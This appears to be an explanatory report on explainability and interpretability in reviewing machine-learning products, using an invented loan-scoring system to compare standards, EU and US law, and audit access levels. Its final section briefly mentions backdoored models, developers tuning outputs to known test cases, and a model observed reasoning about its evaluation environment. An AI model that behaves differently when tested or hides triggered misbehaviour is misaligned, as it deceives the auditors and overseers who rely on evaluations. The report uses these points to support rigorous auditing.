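# Explainability and interpretability in the quality assurance of machine-learning products

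## What a quality reviewer examines, and the two kinds of understanding

Explainability and interpretability are properties of products that use machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples. Explainability is whether people can get reasons for the product's outputs, and interpretability is how far they can understand its internal workings. Both matter to quality assurance, the work of checking a product against its requirements and deciding whether it is fit for use. A reviewer of ordinary software can read the code that makes the decisions, but a machine-learning product usually makes them using a large collection of numbers, and a reviewer who reads those seldom learns why the product did what it did.

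### The product, its model and its test score

A machine-learning product includes ordinary software as well as a model. The chapter *From Models to Systems* in Kästner's textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (2025) gives the example of a start-up that sells transcription. Its model turns uploaded audio into text, but the company still has to build a user interface and other ordinary software around it. A reviewer therefore has three things to examine: the training data, the trained model, and the software that supplies the model's input and acts on its results.

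The worked examples below use an invented product, a loan-scoring system. A lender has records of past loans, each listing facts about the application (income, existing debt, missed payments, the broker who sent it in) and whether the borrower repaid. The facts about the application, in the form the model receives them, are its features. Engineers train a model on the records. For each new application, the model returns the predicted risk of default as a number between 0 and 1. The surrounding software declines the application if the number is 0.20 or more, and sends a letter. This cut-off is not part of the model. Somebody at the lender chose it, and a programmer wrote it into the software. Asking why the product declined someone therefore means asking about both the score and the rule that turns it into a decision.

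Nobody wrote a comparable rule for the score itself. In *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus*, the course outline for a software testers' certificate, Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues (2026) contrast this with conventional programming, where developers spell out each step and a tester can check the code against the requirement. Training instead adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs fit the records. Their example is an image recogniser that picks out cats after training on pictures of cats, though no programmer has coded what a cat looks like. The requirement often begins as a vague goal (for the lender, "approve people who will repay") and reaches the model only implicitly, through the data. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues warn, in a passage about safety-related systems, that this can make it too hard to trace a requirement to its implementation, a problem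 the loan model shares.

Statistical testing does much of what a specification would do. The people responsible first agree on an acceptance criterion, a testable condition that the product must meet to pass review. The syllabus's example is 95 per cent accuracy for an image recognition system. Engineers hold back part of the data during training and then count how often the finished model gets those cases right. This test is useful, but it counts a right answer regardless of how the model reached it.

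Suppose the lender holds back 1,000 past loans. One broker sent in 100 of them, and 60 of those borrowers defaulted, because nearly all of that broker's customers at the time worked in a factory that then closed. Of the other 900 borrowers, 45 defaulted. Suppose also that training has produced a model that uses nothing except the broker's name. It gives that broker's customers a risk of 0.60 and everybody else 0.05, so the product would decline the 100 and approve the 900. It would be right about 60 + 855 = 915 loans, which passes a criterion of 90 per cent accuracy, and it would have used no fact about anyone's finances. (The bar is low, since approving all 1,000 would score 89.5 per cent. A higher bar would still be a count of right answers.)

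The broker's name is a spurious feature, an input pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not for a valid reason. A year later the broker has ordinary customers, of whom 5 in 100 default, and the product rejects 95 people who would have repaid. Accuracy on the same mix of applications falls to 86 per cent. Testing on the held-back loans could not have revealed this problem, because they came from the same years as the training loans and contained the same pattern. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues rightly ask for test data that represent what the model will receive in operation, but the lender has no records of next year's applicants.

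### Two kinds of understanding

A reviewer who suspects a fault like this can look for it in the outputs, by asking why the product declined a particular applicant, or in the model, by trying to find out what it computes from the broker's name. The two working definitions follow that division. Explainability is the capacity to give people reasons for a product's outputs, and interpretability is the degree to which people can understand a model's internal workings. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, a framework for describing how explanations come about, defines the explainability of a result and the interpretability of a model in nearly these terms. Zhong adds that both are capacities and don't guarantee that any given explanation matches the model. Both also depend on the person, since an engineer may understand a model that the applicant cannot.

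Usage varies a good deal. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers. Ten tied explainability to a model's outputs, ten tied interpretability to its internals, and seven called the words interchangeable. At least two people therefore gave one of these definitions and also called the words interchangeable. TS 6254, a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC (2025), uses "explainability" for the whole field.

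People often confuse this distinction with another, which concerns when the understanding is introduced. Developers can build it in by choosing an inherently interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to read its decision process directly. Or someone can apply a post hoc method, which analyzes a model after training. Raj (2025), in *Clarifying Model Transparency*, merges the two distinctions, treating interpretability as mainly built in and explainability as mainly post hoc. This fits many everyday cases, but not the researcher who studies the internals of a trained neural network to see how it works, because that work is post hoc but concerns the internals. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, separate the two distinctions and allow each property to come from either design or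 later analysis, although they use "explainability" to mean the link between a model and established scientific knowledge. Combining the two distinctions gives four cases, described here using the working definitions instead of theirs.

| | Built in | Post hoc |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of internals (interpretability) | A small decision tree | Circuit analysis |
| Reasons for outputs (explainability) | Reasons that the product, by design, writes with each answer | Shapley attributions |

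A decision tree is a series of questions about the applicant that ends in a score, and if there are half a dozen questions, a person can follow it on paper. In circuit analysis, researchers search a neural network (a model made of many layers of simple arithmetic units) for a circuit, a subset of its parts and connections that they credit with one behaviour. Shapley attributions are one kind of feature attribution, a set of numbers that divides an output among the input features, for example by assigning part of the risk score to debt and part to the broker. The lender's engineers could also train the product to output a sentence of reasons with each score, an approach ISO/IEC list as "rationale generation as auxiliary output".

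The table mainly sorts uses of techniques, not the techniques themselves. For example, the small tree also gives reasons for a single output if someone follows one applicant's path through it and describes that path in words. Zhong makes the related point that even an inherently interpretable model needs someone to communicate its result.

A reviewer should be cautious when an explanation is described as "built in". *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, applies a stricter test, which requires the understandable component to be part of the computation, so that changing it changes the output. The tree passes because altering one of its questions alters scores. The sentence of reasons may well fail. If the engineers delete it and the applicant's score stays at 0.60, the sentence had no part in producing the score, and its inclusion in the design is no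 evidence that it is true.

### Terms for judging an explanation

A local explanation covers one output, such as why a particular applicant scored 0.60, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole, such as what raises scores in general. Built-in and post hoc explanations can each be local or global. One path through a decision tree is local and the entire tree is global. Attributions start out local, but an analyst can collect them over a whole dataset to support a global analysis. The scale affects what a reviewer can claim. A reviewer who finds that the broker's name dominates the attribution for one declined applicant has something to look into, and can report a pattern if the same is true for all 100 of that broker's customers.

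One of those 100 customers, who scored 0.60, has debts equal to 55 per cent of income. The lender's letter gives these debts as the reason for declining the application. The applicant finds this convincing, and most loan officers would too, but the model never used the debts. The explanation is plausible but not faithful. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, and faithfulness is how closely it matches what produced the output. An explanation like this can do more harm in a review than an obviously silly one, because nobody thinks to check it.

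The people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed said that useful explanations are faithful and easy to understand, two qualities that can conflict. ISO/IEC accept that an explanation for an end user, such as a loan applicant, may favour what the person can understand and control over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. A developer looking for a bug cannot accept that trade-off. Sometimes one explanation serves both people. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision, and for this applicant it is "apply through a different broker". The applicant can act on that, and a reviewer can see from it that the decision wrongly depends on the broker.

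ISO/IEC distinguish a rationale, which is a reason that affected the model's decision, from a justification, which is a reason sufficient for the decision that may not have affected it. Suppose the lender's written policy is to refuse anyone whose debts exceed half of their income, but the model declined the applicant because of the broker's name. The applicant's debts are then a justification for declining, and the broker's name is the rationale. Under the ISO/IEC definition an explanation may express either, so a supplier who has promised "an explanation" in this sense can keep the promise by giving a reason that played no part in the decision.

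*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) similarly distinguishes "introspective" explanations from "post hoc rationalisation", and classes most current explanation systems as rationalisation. According to the paper, knowing which kind one has is vital for correcting faults and for compliance, since a rationalisation may fit the observed behaviour but have little to do with the underlying fault. That seems right, but the name "post hoc rationalisation" is unfortunate, because an analysis made after training can be faithful, and testing is needed to find out whether it is.

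The phrase "black box" also covers two different obstacles. In *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning*, Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus (2026) quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's 2019 definition of a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. ISO/IEC use "closed box" for a system from which the reviewer can obtain only outputs, and "opaque box" for a model that people cannot understand by reading it, even with full access.

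Suppose the loan model were a scorecard, a short table of points for income, debts and missed payments that anyone could add up by hand, but the supplier ran it on its own servers and returned only the final score. The model would be closed but not opaque, because a reviewer who saw the table could understand it. A large neural network whose developer has published the weights (the parameters on its connections) is open but opaque. Anyone can download it and inspect every number, but as ISO/IEC remark, a structure of millions of parameters is not usually intelligible. For the scorecard, a reviewer should ask for access, which a clause in the supply contract can provide. The network is already accessible, so the reviewer instead needs a method of analysis and the time to apply it. A large model that customers can reach only through an interface presents both obstacles.

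### Explanation as a product feature and as a test tool

A reviewer can test the explanations a product gives, or use explanations as a method of testing. ISO/IEC guidance on verification and validation covers these in separate clauses, one on evaluating the explainability component and another on what explainability contributes to evaluation.

The lender's letter is a product feature. The reviewer checks that it goes out with every refusal, that applicants understand it, and, if the requirement calls for the real reasons, that it is faithful. The attributions that the reviewer computes for the 1,000 held-back loans are a test tool. Applicants don't see them, and the reviewer uses them to find faults such as the reliance on the broker's name.

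Both roles are common in practice. Of the 15 people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed, seven had worked on projects with explainability as a main requirement, five had treated it as an additional feature, and three had treated it as neither. Most interviewees wanted explanations to justify outputs and win users' trust. According to the chapter *Explainability* in Kästner's textbook, however, the main users of explanation tools are developers, who use them to evaluate and debug models. The interviews are too few to show which role is more common, and a reviewer should expect to meet either, often both in the same product.

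Mistakes have different consequences in the two roles. A false reason in the letter is a product defect that reaches the customer. When the reviewer's own analysis contains a false attribution, the review itself is defective, and the reviewer may pass the model that looks only at brokers or ask the engineers to fix a fault that does not exist.

The roles can also overlap. If the lender's software writes its letters from Shapley attributions, and the reviewer checks the letters against the same attributions, a match shows only that the software copied the numbers correctly. The reviewer needs evidence from another source, and one simple way to get it is to submit the same application with a different broker's name and see whether the score changes. In the invented model, it would drop from 0.60 to 0.05.

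## Decide which of the two a requirement asks for

Suppose the lender buys its loan-scoring system from a supplier, and the contract requires the system to be "explainable". The supplier delivers a description of how the model combines the features into a score, but the lender expected a reason for each refusal. Both can cite a published definition, because standards bodies, researchers and lawmakers use "explainability" and "interpretability" in different and sometimes opposite ways. A reviewer must therefore work out what evidence a clause calls for before testing the system against it.

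### Definitions in standards and syllabuses

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation". It defines interpretability as the meaning of a system's output, given what its designers built the system to do. This is nearly the reverse of the working definitions, which tie explainability to outputs.

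The chapter's practical advice makes the same distinction. NIST recommends addressing a lack of explainability by describing how the system functions, in terms suited to the reader's role and skill, and a lack of interpretability by telling people why the system made a particular prediction. Under these definitions, the supplier's description satisfies the contract, and the lender should have asked for an "interpretable" system.

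The reversal is not exact, because NIST's interpretability also includes what an output means to the person using it. A loan officer who sees 0.60 needs to know that it is a predicted risk of default and that the product declines at 0.20, but neither fact explains why the score is 0.60. NIST also calls the two properties distinct but lists "explainable and interpretable" as a single characteristic of trustworthy AI, so a contract that copies the list includes both meanings without separating them. Citations of the framework should give the version number, since these definitions come from version 1.0 and NIST has announced that a revision is in progress.

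ISO/IEC TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), uses "explainability" as its umbrella term and defines it as a property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. A note adds that explainability methods include both those that produce explanations and those that help people make their own interpretations. ISO/IEC chose a single term to help organisations comply with regulations "labelled one way or another". Under this definition, whether the supplier's description satisfies the contract depends on the audience, which the clause about the loan system does not name.

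Software testers may have learned either of two other vocabularies. The *Certified Tester AI Testing (CT-AI) Syllabus* (2021), the first version of the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) syllabus for its AI testing certificate, defined three properties. Transparency was how easily someone could determine the algorithm and training data behind a model. Interpretability was how well various stakeholders, including users, could understand the technology. Explainability was how easily users could determine how the system reached a particular result. The last two are close to the working definitions, although "the technology" is broader than one model's internals.

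The 2021 syllabus also gave ways of checking each property. Testers checked transparency by comparing the documentation with the actual algorithm and data. For interpretability and explainability, the syllabus's acceptance criteria suggested questioning users, or people with a similar background if users were unavailable. This tests only whether an explanation is plausible, so the applicant whose letter wrongly blames debts would still answer favourably. Elsewhere the syllabus suggests changing the inputs and watching the outputs, which could reveal the letter's error, but this method is not in the table of acceptance criteria.

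The April 2026 version by Dussa-Zieger and colleagues drops this three-part scheme. Its chapter on quality follows ISO/IEC 25059, which adapts the general software quality model to AI. As the syllabus presents that standard, the new and modified characteristics include transparency but not explainability or interpretability. Transparency now means the degree to which stakeholders receive appropriate information about the system. It counts both as a quality of the product (how people interact with it) and as a quality of its use (whether they are satisfied). Explainability has moved to a passage on safety-related systems, where the syllabus calls it essential to understand "how and why the system makes decisions". The only sample acceptance criterion for explainability concerns a nuclear power plant. The glossary has an entry for "explainable AI", the field of study, but not for explainability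 or interpretability.

The new meaning of transparency could easily mislead the lender. One of the syllabus's sample criteria for transparency is that the system can report the version number of the model in use and link to its documentation. A loan system could meet that criterion without giving reasons for its decisions.

Applied to the loan contract, the four documents lead to different deliveries.

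| Source of the definition | What would satisfy "explainable" | What would satisfy "interpretable" |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | A description of how the model computes scores | The reason for a refusal, and what 0.60 means |
| ISO/IEC | Whatever lets the named audience grasp the reasons for the system's behaviour | The same, since one word covers both |
| ISTQB, 2021 | Users who can tell how the system reached a given score | Stakeholders who understand the technology |
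| Dussa-Zieger and colleagues, 2026 | Undefined | Undefined |

### Whether the distinction is worth keeping

Researchers do not agree on what the two words mean either. Zachary Lipton's essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) uses interpretability as the broad term and divides it into transparency (how the model works) and post hoc explanation (what else people can learn from the model). Cynthia Rudin, in a 2019 paper arguing for readable models in high-stakes decisions, separates models that people can understand directly from black boxes that need a second model to explain them. Tim Miller, in a 2019 review of social science research on explanation, treats the two words as equivalent.

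Zhong sorts the literature by whether it treats interpretability and explainability as implying each other. Some researchers hold that a model with transparent internals can explain its outputs by default. Others hold that an explainable model is automatically interpretable, but an interpretable one may not yield a valid explanation. A third group uses the words interchangeably. In a contract, the first group would say that a supplier who delivers a readable scorecard has also met an "explainable" clause. A reviewer should be slower to agree, because an applicant who never sees the scorecard still has no reason for the refusal.

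In interviews by Dhaini and colleagues, seven of 15 participants called "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeable, which suggests that people who work in the field are about as divided as its literature. Practitioners used simpler and more consistent terms than researchers did, but the groups were so small that this is only a hint. Most participants wanted common definitions, and one, a data scientist at a delivery platform, thought they would be especially useful for products that affect people's lives. For simplicity, Dhaini and colleagues use "explainability" for both ideas in the rest of their paper.

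As that decision illustrates, people can do careful work without the distinction, which is the best argument for dropping it. ISO/IEC replace it with more specific properties of what an audience needs, such as the audience's expertise and the scope, completeness and depth of the information. A clause that specified all of these would hardly need the words "explainability" or "interpretability". Keeping both words is also risky, because a reader who has learned one pair of definitions may assume that everyone uses it. For example, a tester trained in 2021 who reads a contract based on the NIST framework would confidently look for the wrong property.

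Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, argues that interpretability and explainability differ in kind and that neither can replace the other. Leblanc calls a model interpretable to the extent that a given person can understand its decision process by looking at the model alone, and uses explainability to refer to methods that present information the model does not show by itself. Even a simple model, for example, does not show which training cases influenced it most.

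Leblanc uses Anscombe's quartet as an illustration, four small datasets that statisticians use in teaching. Their averages and best-fitting straight lines are almost identical, but their plots look completely different, so a person who reads only the fitted line cannot tell which dataset it came from. The loan product has the same problem. If its model were a readable scorecard that added points for one broker, a reviewer would see that the broker affects the score, but would need the loan records to find out whether that broker sought out risky borrowers or had customers at a factory that closed.

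Leblanc makes a similar point about fairness. A model may ignore a sensitive characteristic, such as sex, and still use ordinary features that carry the same information. Reading the model shows exactly how it uses those features, but the reviewer still needs statistics about its decisions to judge whether it treats groups fairly.

Conversely, the supplier could give a faithful reason for each of the 1,000 held-back loans, and the lender might still not know how the model treats a kind of applicant who does not appear among them. Someone who understood the model's internals might be able to tell.

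The argument from evidence is stronger, because a reviewer who merges the two ideas may accept one kind of delivery in place of the other. But it supports keeping the ideas separate and gives little support for using the two terms. Leblanc observes that authors often write "interpretability" when they mean what the paper calls explainability, and adds that the opposite does not happen. NIST's definition, published the same year, is nearly a counterexample. A reviewer should distinguish reasons for outputs from understanding of internals, and should not expect either label in a contract to show which one its author meant.

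### What EU law requires

A contract clause often exists because of a legal duty, which sets a minimum whatever the clause says. Several of Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees found it hard to work out what regulations such as the EU AI Act require of them, partly because the legal texts use "interpret" and "explain" without following any of the technical definitions.

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which under Annex III include systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals. The loan product would therefore be high-risk in the EU. Under the Act, the supplier is the provider because it develops the system, and the lender is the deployer because it uses the system.

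Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The word "interpret" suggests interpretability, but here it refers to the output, so a reviewer who prepared evidence about how the neural network works internally would have the wrong evidence. The article requires instructions that, where applicable, describe what the system can do to help explain its output. Article 14, on human oversight, similarly requires that the people who supervise the system can interpret its output correctly, understand its capacities and limitations, and override it. Understanding the limitations requires some knowledge of the whole model, such as the kinds of applicant for whom its scores are unreliable, but a supervisor can learn this from test results without knowing how the model works internally.

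Annex IV comes closest to requiring interpretability in the sense used here. The provider's technical documentation must include the general logic of the system, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for, and the relevance of its parameters. This documentation is mainly for the authorities and the bodies that assess conformity, which need to know about the model as a whole. However, a description of the "general logic" is much less detailed than an account of every computation in a neural network.

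Article 86 gives a person seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system the right to an explanation from the deployer. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Besides the score, the lender would have to tell the loan applicant whether the software declines automatically at 0.20 or a loan officer looks at the case first. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

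An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as machinery start on August 2, 2028. Articles 13 and 14 and the duty to draw up the documentation described in Annex IV are in the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a separate chapter on enforcement and remedies, so a lender should take legal advice before assuming that the postponement covers it too.

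Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a person subject to a significant decision made solely by automated means the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years lawyers disputed whether this meant a general description of the system or reasons for the individual result. The Court of Justice of the EU answered much of that question on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22.

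The case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer wanted to know how the assessment was made. The Court ruled that a person in this position can require an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the computation meets this duty.

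The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. Under the same ruling, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

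In this report's working terms, the ruling requires explainability for one person's result, and the words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be a rationale, not merely a justification. A letter about debts would therefore not give the broker's customer what the Court described. The ruling also shows why more access to a model's internals is not always better, since the loan model's parameters would be a complete and accurate record of its logic but would be useless to the applicant.

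### What US law and bank supervisors require

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. A lender generally has to notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a completed application. It must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. It cannot say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, so "your predicted risk was above our limit" would not be enough.

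The official commentary on the regulation adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and that the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. The regulation makes no exception for complicated models. The commentary does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it notes that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

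The duty therefore covers little, but what the lender states must be true. The lender in the example would have to name the broker, but not describe how the model turns the broker's name into a score of 0.60. The EU ruling probably requires somewhat more, since it refers to a procedure and principles, and a letter that satisfies Regulation B by naming a single factor might not satisfy the ruling. A product sold in both markets needs to meet both standards.

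A US bank also answers to its supervisors. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter that had been the main guidance on models since 2011. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, mentions interpretability once, in connection with conceptual soundness, the part of validation that examines a model's design and the choices behind it. A reviewer may find it practical to evaluate the theory on which some models rest, but for others, the regulators write, "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical.

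Interpretability is one option among several, and the guidance does not define it. A bank could compare the loan model with a simpler one instead of using interpretability measures. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

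The guidance's definition of a model covers complex quantitative methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories, and excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them. The loan product's trained model falls within this definition. The rule that declines at 0.20 probably does not if someone at the lender just picked the number, although the guidance also discusses how banks use a model's output. A reviewer should still examine the rule, since every refusal depends on it.

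The guidance also covers purchased models. The regulators acknowledge that a supplier may withhold code, data or methods as proprietary, but they still describe it as sound practice for the bank to understand the model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance. If a supplier's refusal to share information leaves a gap in the review, citing the refusal explains the gap but does not fill it.

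In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, lists the rescinded documents that the new guidance replaces. One is a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models. A contract that still cites SR 11-7 or the 1997 bulletin refers to guidance that no longer applies.

The April guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions towards a goal. The regulators called both new and rapidly evolving. The OCC addressed both on November 4, 2026 in *Super Intelligence* (2026), which announced a framework for its examiners. Following an executive order, the agency now uses "super intelligence" for the technologies it used to call artificial intelligence and for their expected progress, so the framework is not limited to systems that surpass people.

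The framework (OCC, 2026) applies mainly to generative and agentic systems and mentions credit decisions among their uses. It suggests that examiners classify a system by the possible consequences of failure, its authority to act and the degree of human oversight, not by its technical sophistication. None of its 16 components has explainability or interpretability in the title, though two cover documentation and transparency. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the framework as a supplement to existing risk management, not a separate regulatory regime.

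The loan product could fall under both texts. If it uses a conventional statistical model to assess risk and a language model to write the refusal letters, the April guidance covers the risk model, and the November framework is more relevant to the letters. Regulation B applies to the letters whichever technology writes them, and neither supervisory text relieves the lender of the duty to state the true principal reasons for a refusal.

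### A procedure for reading a clause

Since the label is unreliable, the reviewer can set it aside and ask about the need behind the clause:

1. Who needs to know? An applicant, a loan officer and a validation team can all appear in one contract under the word "users".
2. What do they need to know? They may need the reasons for a result, the meaning of a score, the limits of the model or the way it computes. If they need reasons, the reviewer should also ask whether these must be the ones that affected the decision.
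3. Does the need concern one output or the whole model?
4. What will they decide with the answer? If nobody can name a decision, the clause may have no purpose that a review could check.

Answering the last question usually answers the others. An applicant deciding whether to dispute a refusal needs to know the real reason for it, while someone deciding whether to approve the model for a year's use needs to know how it will treat future applicants. Ordinary documentation or test results will meet some needs without explainability or interpretability.

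The reviewer should set the label aside unless the contract defines the word or adopts a definition such as NIST's. In that case, the reviewer should replace the word with its definition and ask the same questions. If the answers still allow two readings, the parties should agree on one in writing before the tests begin, because once the results are known, each side has a motive to prefer the reading that favors it. The following three clauses, invented for the loan product, show how much the label can differ from the need.

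The requirement "Decisions shall be interpretable to applicants" asks for local explainability, despite its wording. Applicants whom the product has refused have to decide whether to correct an error in their data, dispute the refusal or apply again in a different way. For this they need the reasons for one output, and the reasons must be the real ones, because an applicant who pays off debts that the model ignores has wasted the money. The reviewer could restate the requirement as "each refusal letter names the features that did most to raise this applicant's score, and no feature that the model did not use". The letter to the broker's customer would then have to name the broker. That would embarrass the lender, but the explanation would be correct and the fault would lie in the model.

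The clause "The scoring model shall be explainable to the lender's validation team" asks for interpretability. The team decides whether the lender may use the model, so it needs to know how the whole model turns features into scores, including for combinations that do not occur in the held-back loans. A file of reasons for 1,000 past decisions would fit the word "explainable" and would be useful evidence. It could reveal the dependence on the broker, for example, but it would describe only those decisions. A restatement might read "the supplier provides enough information about the model's internal workings for the validation team to establish how each feature affects the score". If the supplier objects that nobody can do this for its neural network, the lender finds out before signing. It can then choose a simpler model, or accept a weaker requirement about the model's behaviour and record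 that it has done so.

Suppose a lender's requirement reads, "The system shall be transparent enough for loan officers to oversee it," and the officers may overturn a refusal. The clause has to support two decisions. The officers decide whether to let a particular refusal stand, so they need to know what the score means and which features produced it. They also decide when to distrust the system in general, so they need to know where it performs badly, perhaps with applicants who have a short credit history. Error rates for different groups would show this. The reviewer should split the clause into a requirement for local explanations and a requirement for documented limitations. Neither requires the officers to understand the model's internals. Without the split, the supplier could cite the 2026 syllabus's sample criterion for transparency and offer a screen that displays the model's version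 number, which would not help an officer with either decision.

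## Establish what access the reviewer has and choose techniques to match

Once the parties agree on what a clause means, the reviewer should find out what access the supplier will give them, choose techniques that work with that access, and limit the verdict to claims those techniques can support. For example, the lender's validation team wants to know how each feature affects the score, but no technique can show this if the supplier runs the model on its own servers and returns only "approve" or "decline".

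### Four levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into black-box (sending inputs and seeing outputs), grey-box (some internal information), white-box (everything inside the model) and outside-the-box (information about how developers built and deployed the system). For a scoring product, black-box access is worth splitting into access to scores and access to decisions only, because a reviewer can do much more with scores.

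A reviewer with access only to outputs has the product's decisions on past applications and perhaps on a few test ones. This is enough to compare refusal rates between groups. If the supplier accepts test applications, the reviewer can also change the broker's name on one and see whether the decision changes. However, the reviewer can't see changes in predicted risk that don't cross the cut-off. For example, a feature that raised an applicant's risk from 0.05 to 0.15 would leave the decision at "approve".

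With numeric scores and unlimited queries, a reviewer can use many post hoc techniques, including Shapley attributions and searches for counterfactual explanations, which change inputs and record how the score moves. But the reviewer can usually test only a small fraction of the possible inputs. If an application has 20 features with five possible values each, there are about 95 trillion possible applications, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take about 3,000 years. Sampling helps the reviewer estimate how often failures occur in common cases. If 3,000 applications drawn at random from the lender's usual ones never produce a particular failure, the reviewer can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such applications would produce it. The reviewer still cannot say that the failure never happens, or how common it is among applicants unlike those sampled.

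A reviewer who has the model's weights can record its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. The reviewer can also compute gradients, which measure how much the output would change with a small change to each input. With activations and gradients, the reviewer can do circuit analysis and gradient-based attribution. The reviewer can also fine-tune the model, or train it further, which can bring out abilities that a developer tried to remove.

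Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a chatbot adjusts its answers to the user's politics. An auditor who sees only outputs can only collect conversations in which the chatbot doesn't seem to do this. An auditor who also sees activations can train a classifier to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot treats both alike, though a better classifier might have succeeded. Even a reviewer with full access may not be able to understand a large network, and its weights do not show why it came to depend on a broker.

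That requires the training data and development records, such as design documents, code and the developer's own test results. The records also show what the developers have already tested, so the reviewer can focus on what they haven't. But data and records show only what the model could have learned. A model trained on the lender's past loans might have ignored the broker, and the reviewer would have to test the model to find out.

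### Matching questions to access

Suppose the lender also writes its refusal letters with a language model rented from an AI company. The lender's software sends the applicant's details and the reasons for refusal to the company's servers, which return the text of a letter. The reviewer now has two models to review, with different access to each.

| Product | Question | Least access that will do | Technique |
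|---|---|---|---|
| Loan scores | Does the product refuse one broker's customers more often? | Past decisions | Compare refusal rates by broker |
| Loan scores | Would another broker's name have changed this decision? | Decisions on test applications | Resubmit the application with only the name changed |
| Loan scores | Which features did most to raise this score? | Scores and unlimited queries | Shapley attributions |
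| Loan scores | How does the network compute the broker's effect? | Weights and activations | Circuit analysis |
| Loan scores | Why did the model learn to use the broker's name? | Training data and development records | Compare default rates by broker; read the notes on choosing features |
| Letters | Do letters give the reasons that the software supplied? | Letters and supplied reasons | Compare the two |
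| Letters | Does the applicant's name affect the tone? | Unlimited queries | Request many letters for pairs of applications that differ only in the name |
| Letters | How close did the model come to naming another reason? | Probabilities of possible next words | Compare the probabilities of the alternatives |
| Letters | Does the model internally distinguish applicants by ethnicity? | Activations | Train a classifier on the activations |
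| Letters | Did the training text link ethnicity with debt? | Training data | Search the data |

The test of tone needs many letters because a language model can write a different one each time it receives the same details.

The reviewer will usually be unable to answer the last two questions about the letters. The lender cannot give access to the internals of a model it only rents, but it can provide the instructions its software sends, a log of past letters and an account for test queries. If a clause depends on the model's internals, the lender has to get the evidence from the AI company, switch to a model with published weights, or accept a weaker clause. Switching may not answer the question about training text, since developers often publish weights without the training data.

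A reviewer can still use an open model to find things to try on a closed one. Casper and colleagues report that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, on open models first. Analysis of the open model only suggests what to try, and the evidence comes from trying the attack on the closed model.

### Whether outputs are enough

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more than the model's outputs. One reason they give is that auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and have to guess which ones matter, so they miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. An extreme example is a backdoor, where somebody has trained the model to misbehave only when a particular pattern appears in the input.

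Outputs also don't show which part of a product produced a given behavior. Suppose the letter-writing model often mentioned applicants' nationality, and a filter deleted those sentences before the letters went out. A reviewer who saw only finished letters would not know that only the filter kept nationality out of them. A developer who knows the test cases can also adjust the outputs for those cases and leave the fault in place. Even when a reviewer finds a fault by examining outputs, the engineers learn little about its cause. They can train the model on the failed examples, but this may not fix the underlying problem.

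*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least black-box access. Such access provides concrete evidence about the specific system, works for any kind of model and carries fewer risks than stronger access. The paper also says the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. This is roughly true for the loan model, provided the supplier deploys the version the reviewer tested. It is less reliable for language models, which may recognise a test and behave differently. When the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it observed the model reasoning about the evaluation environment.

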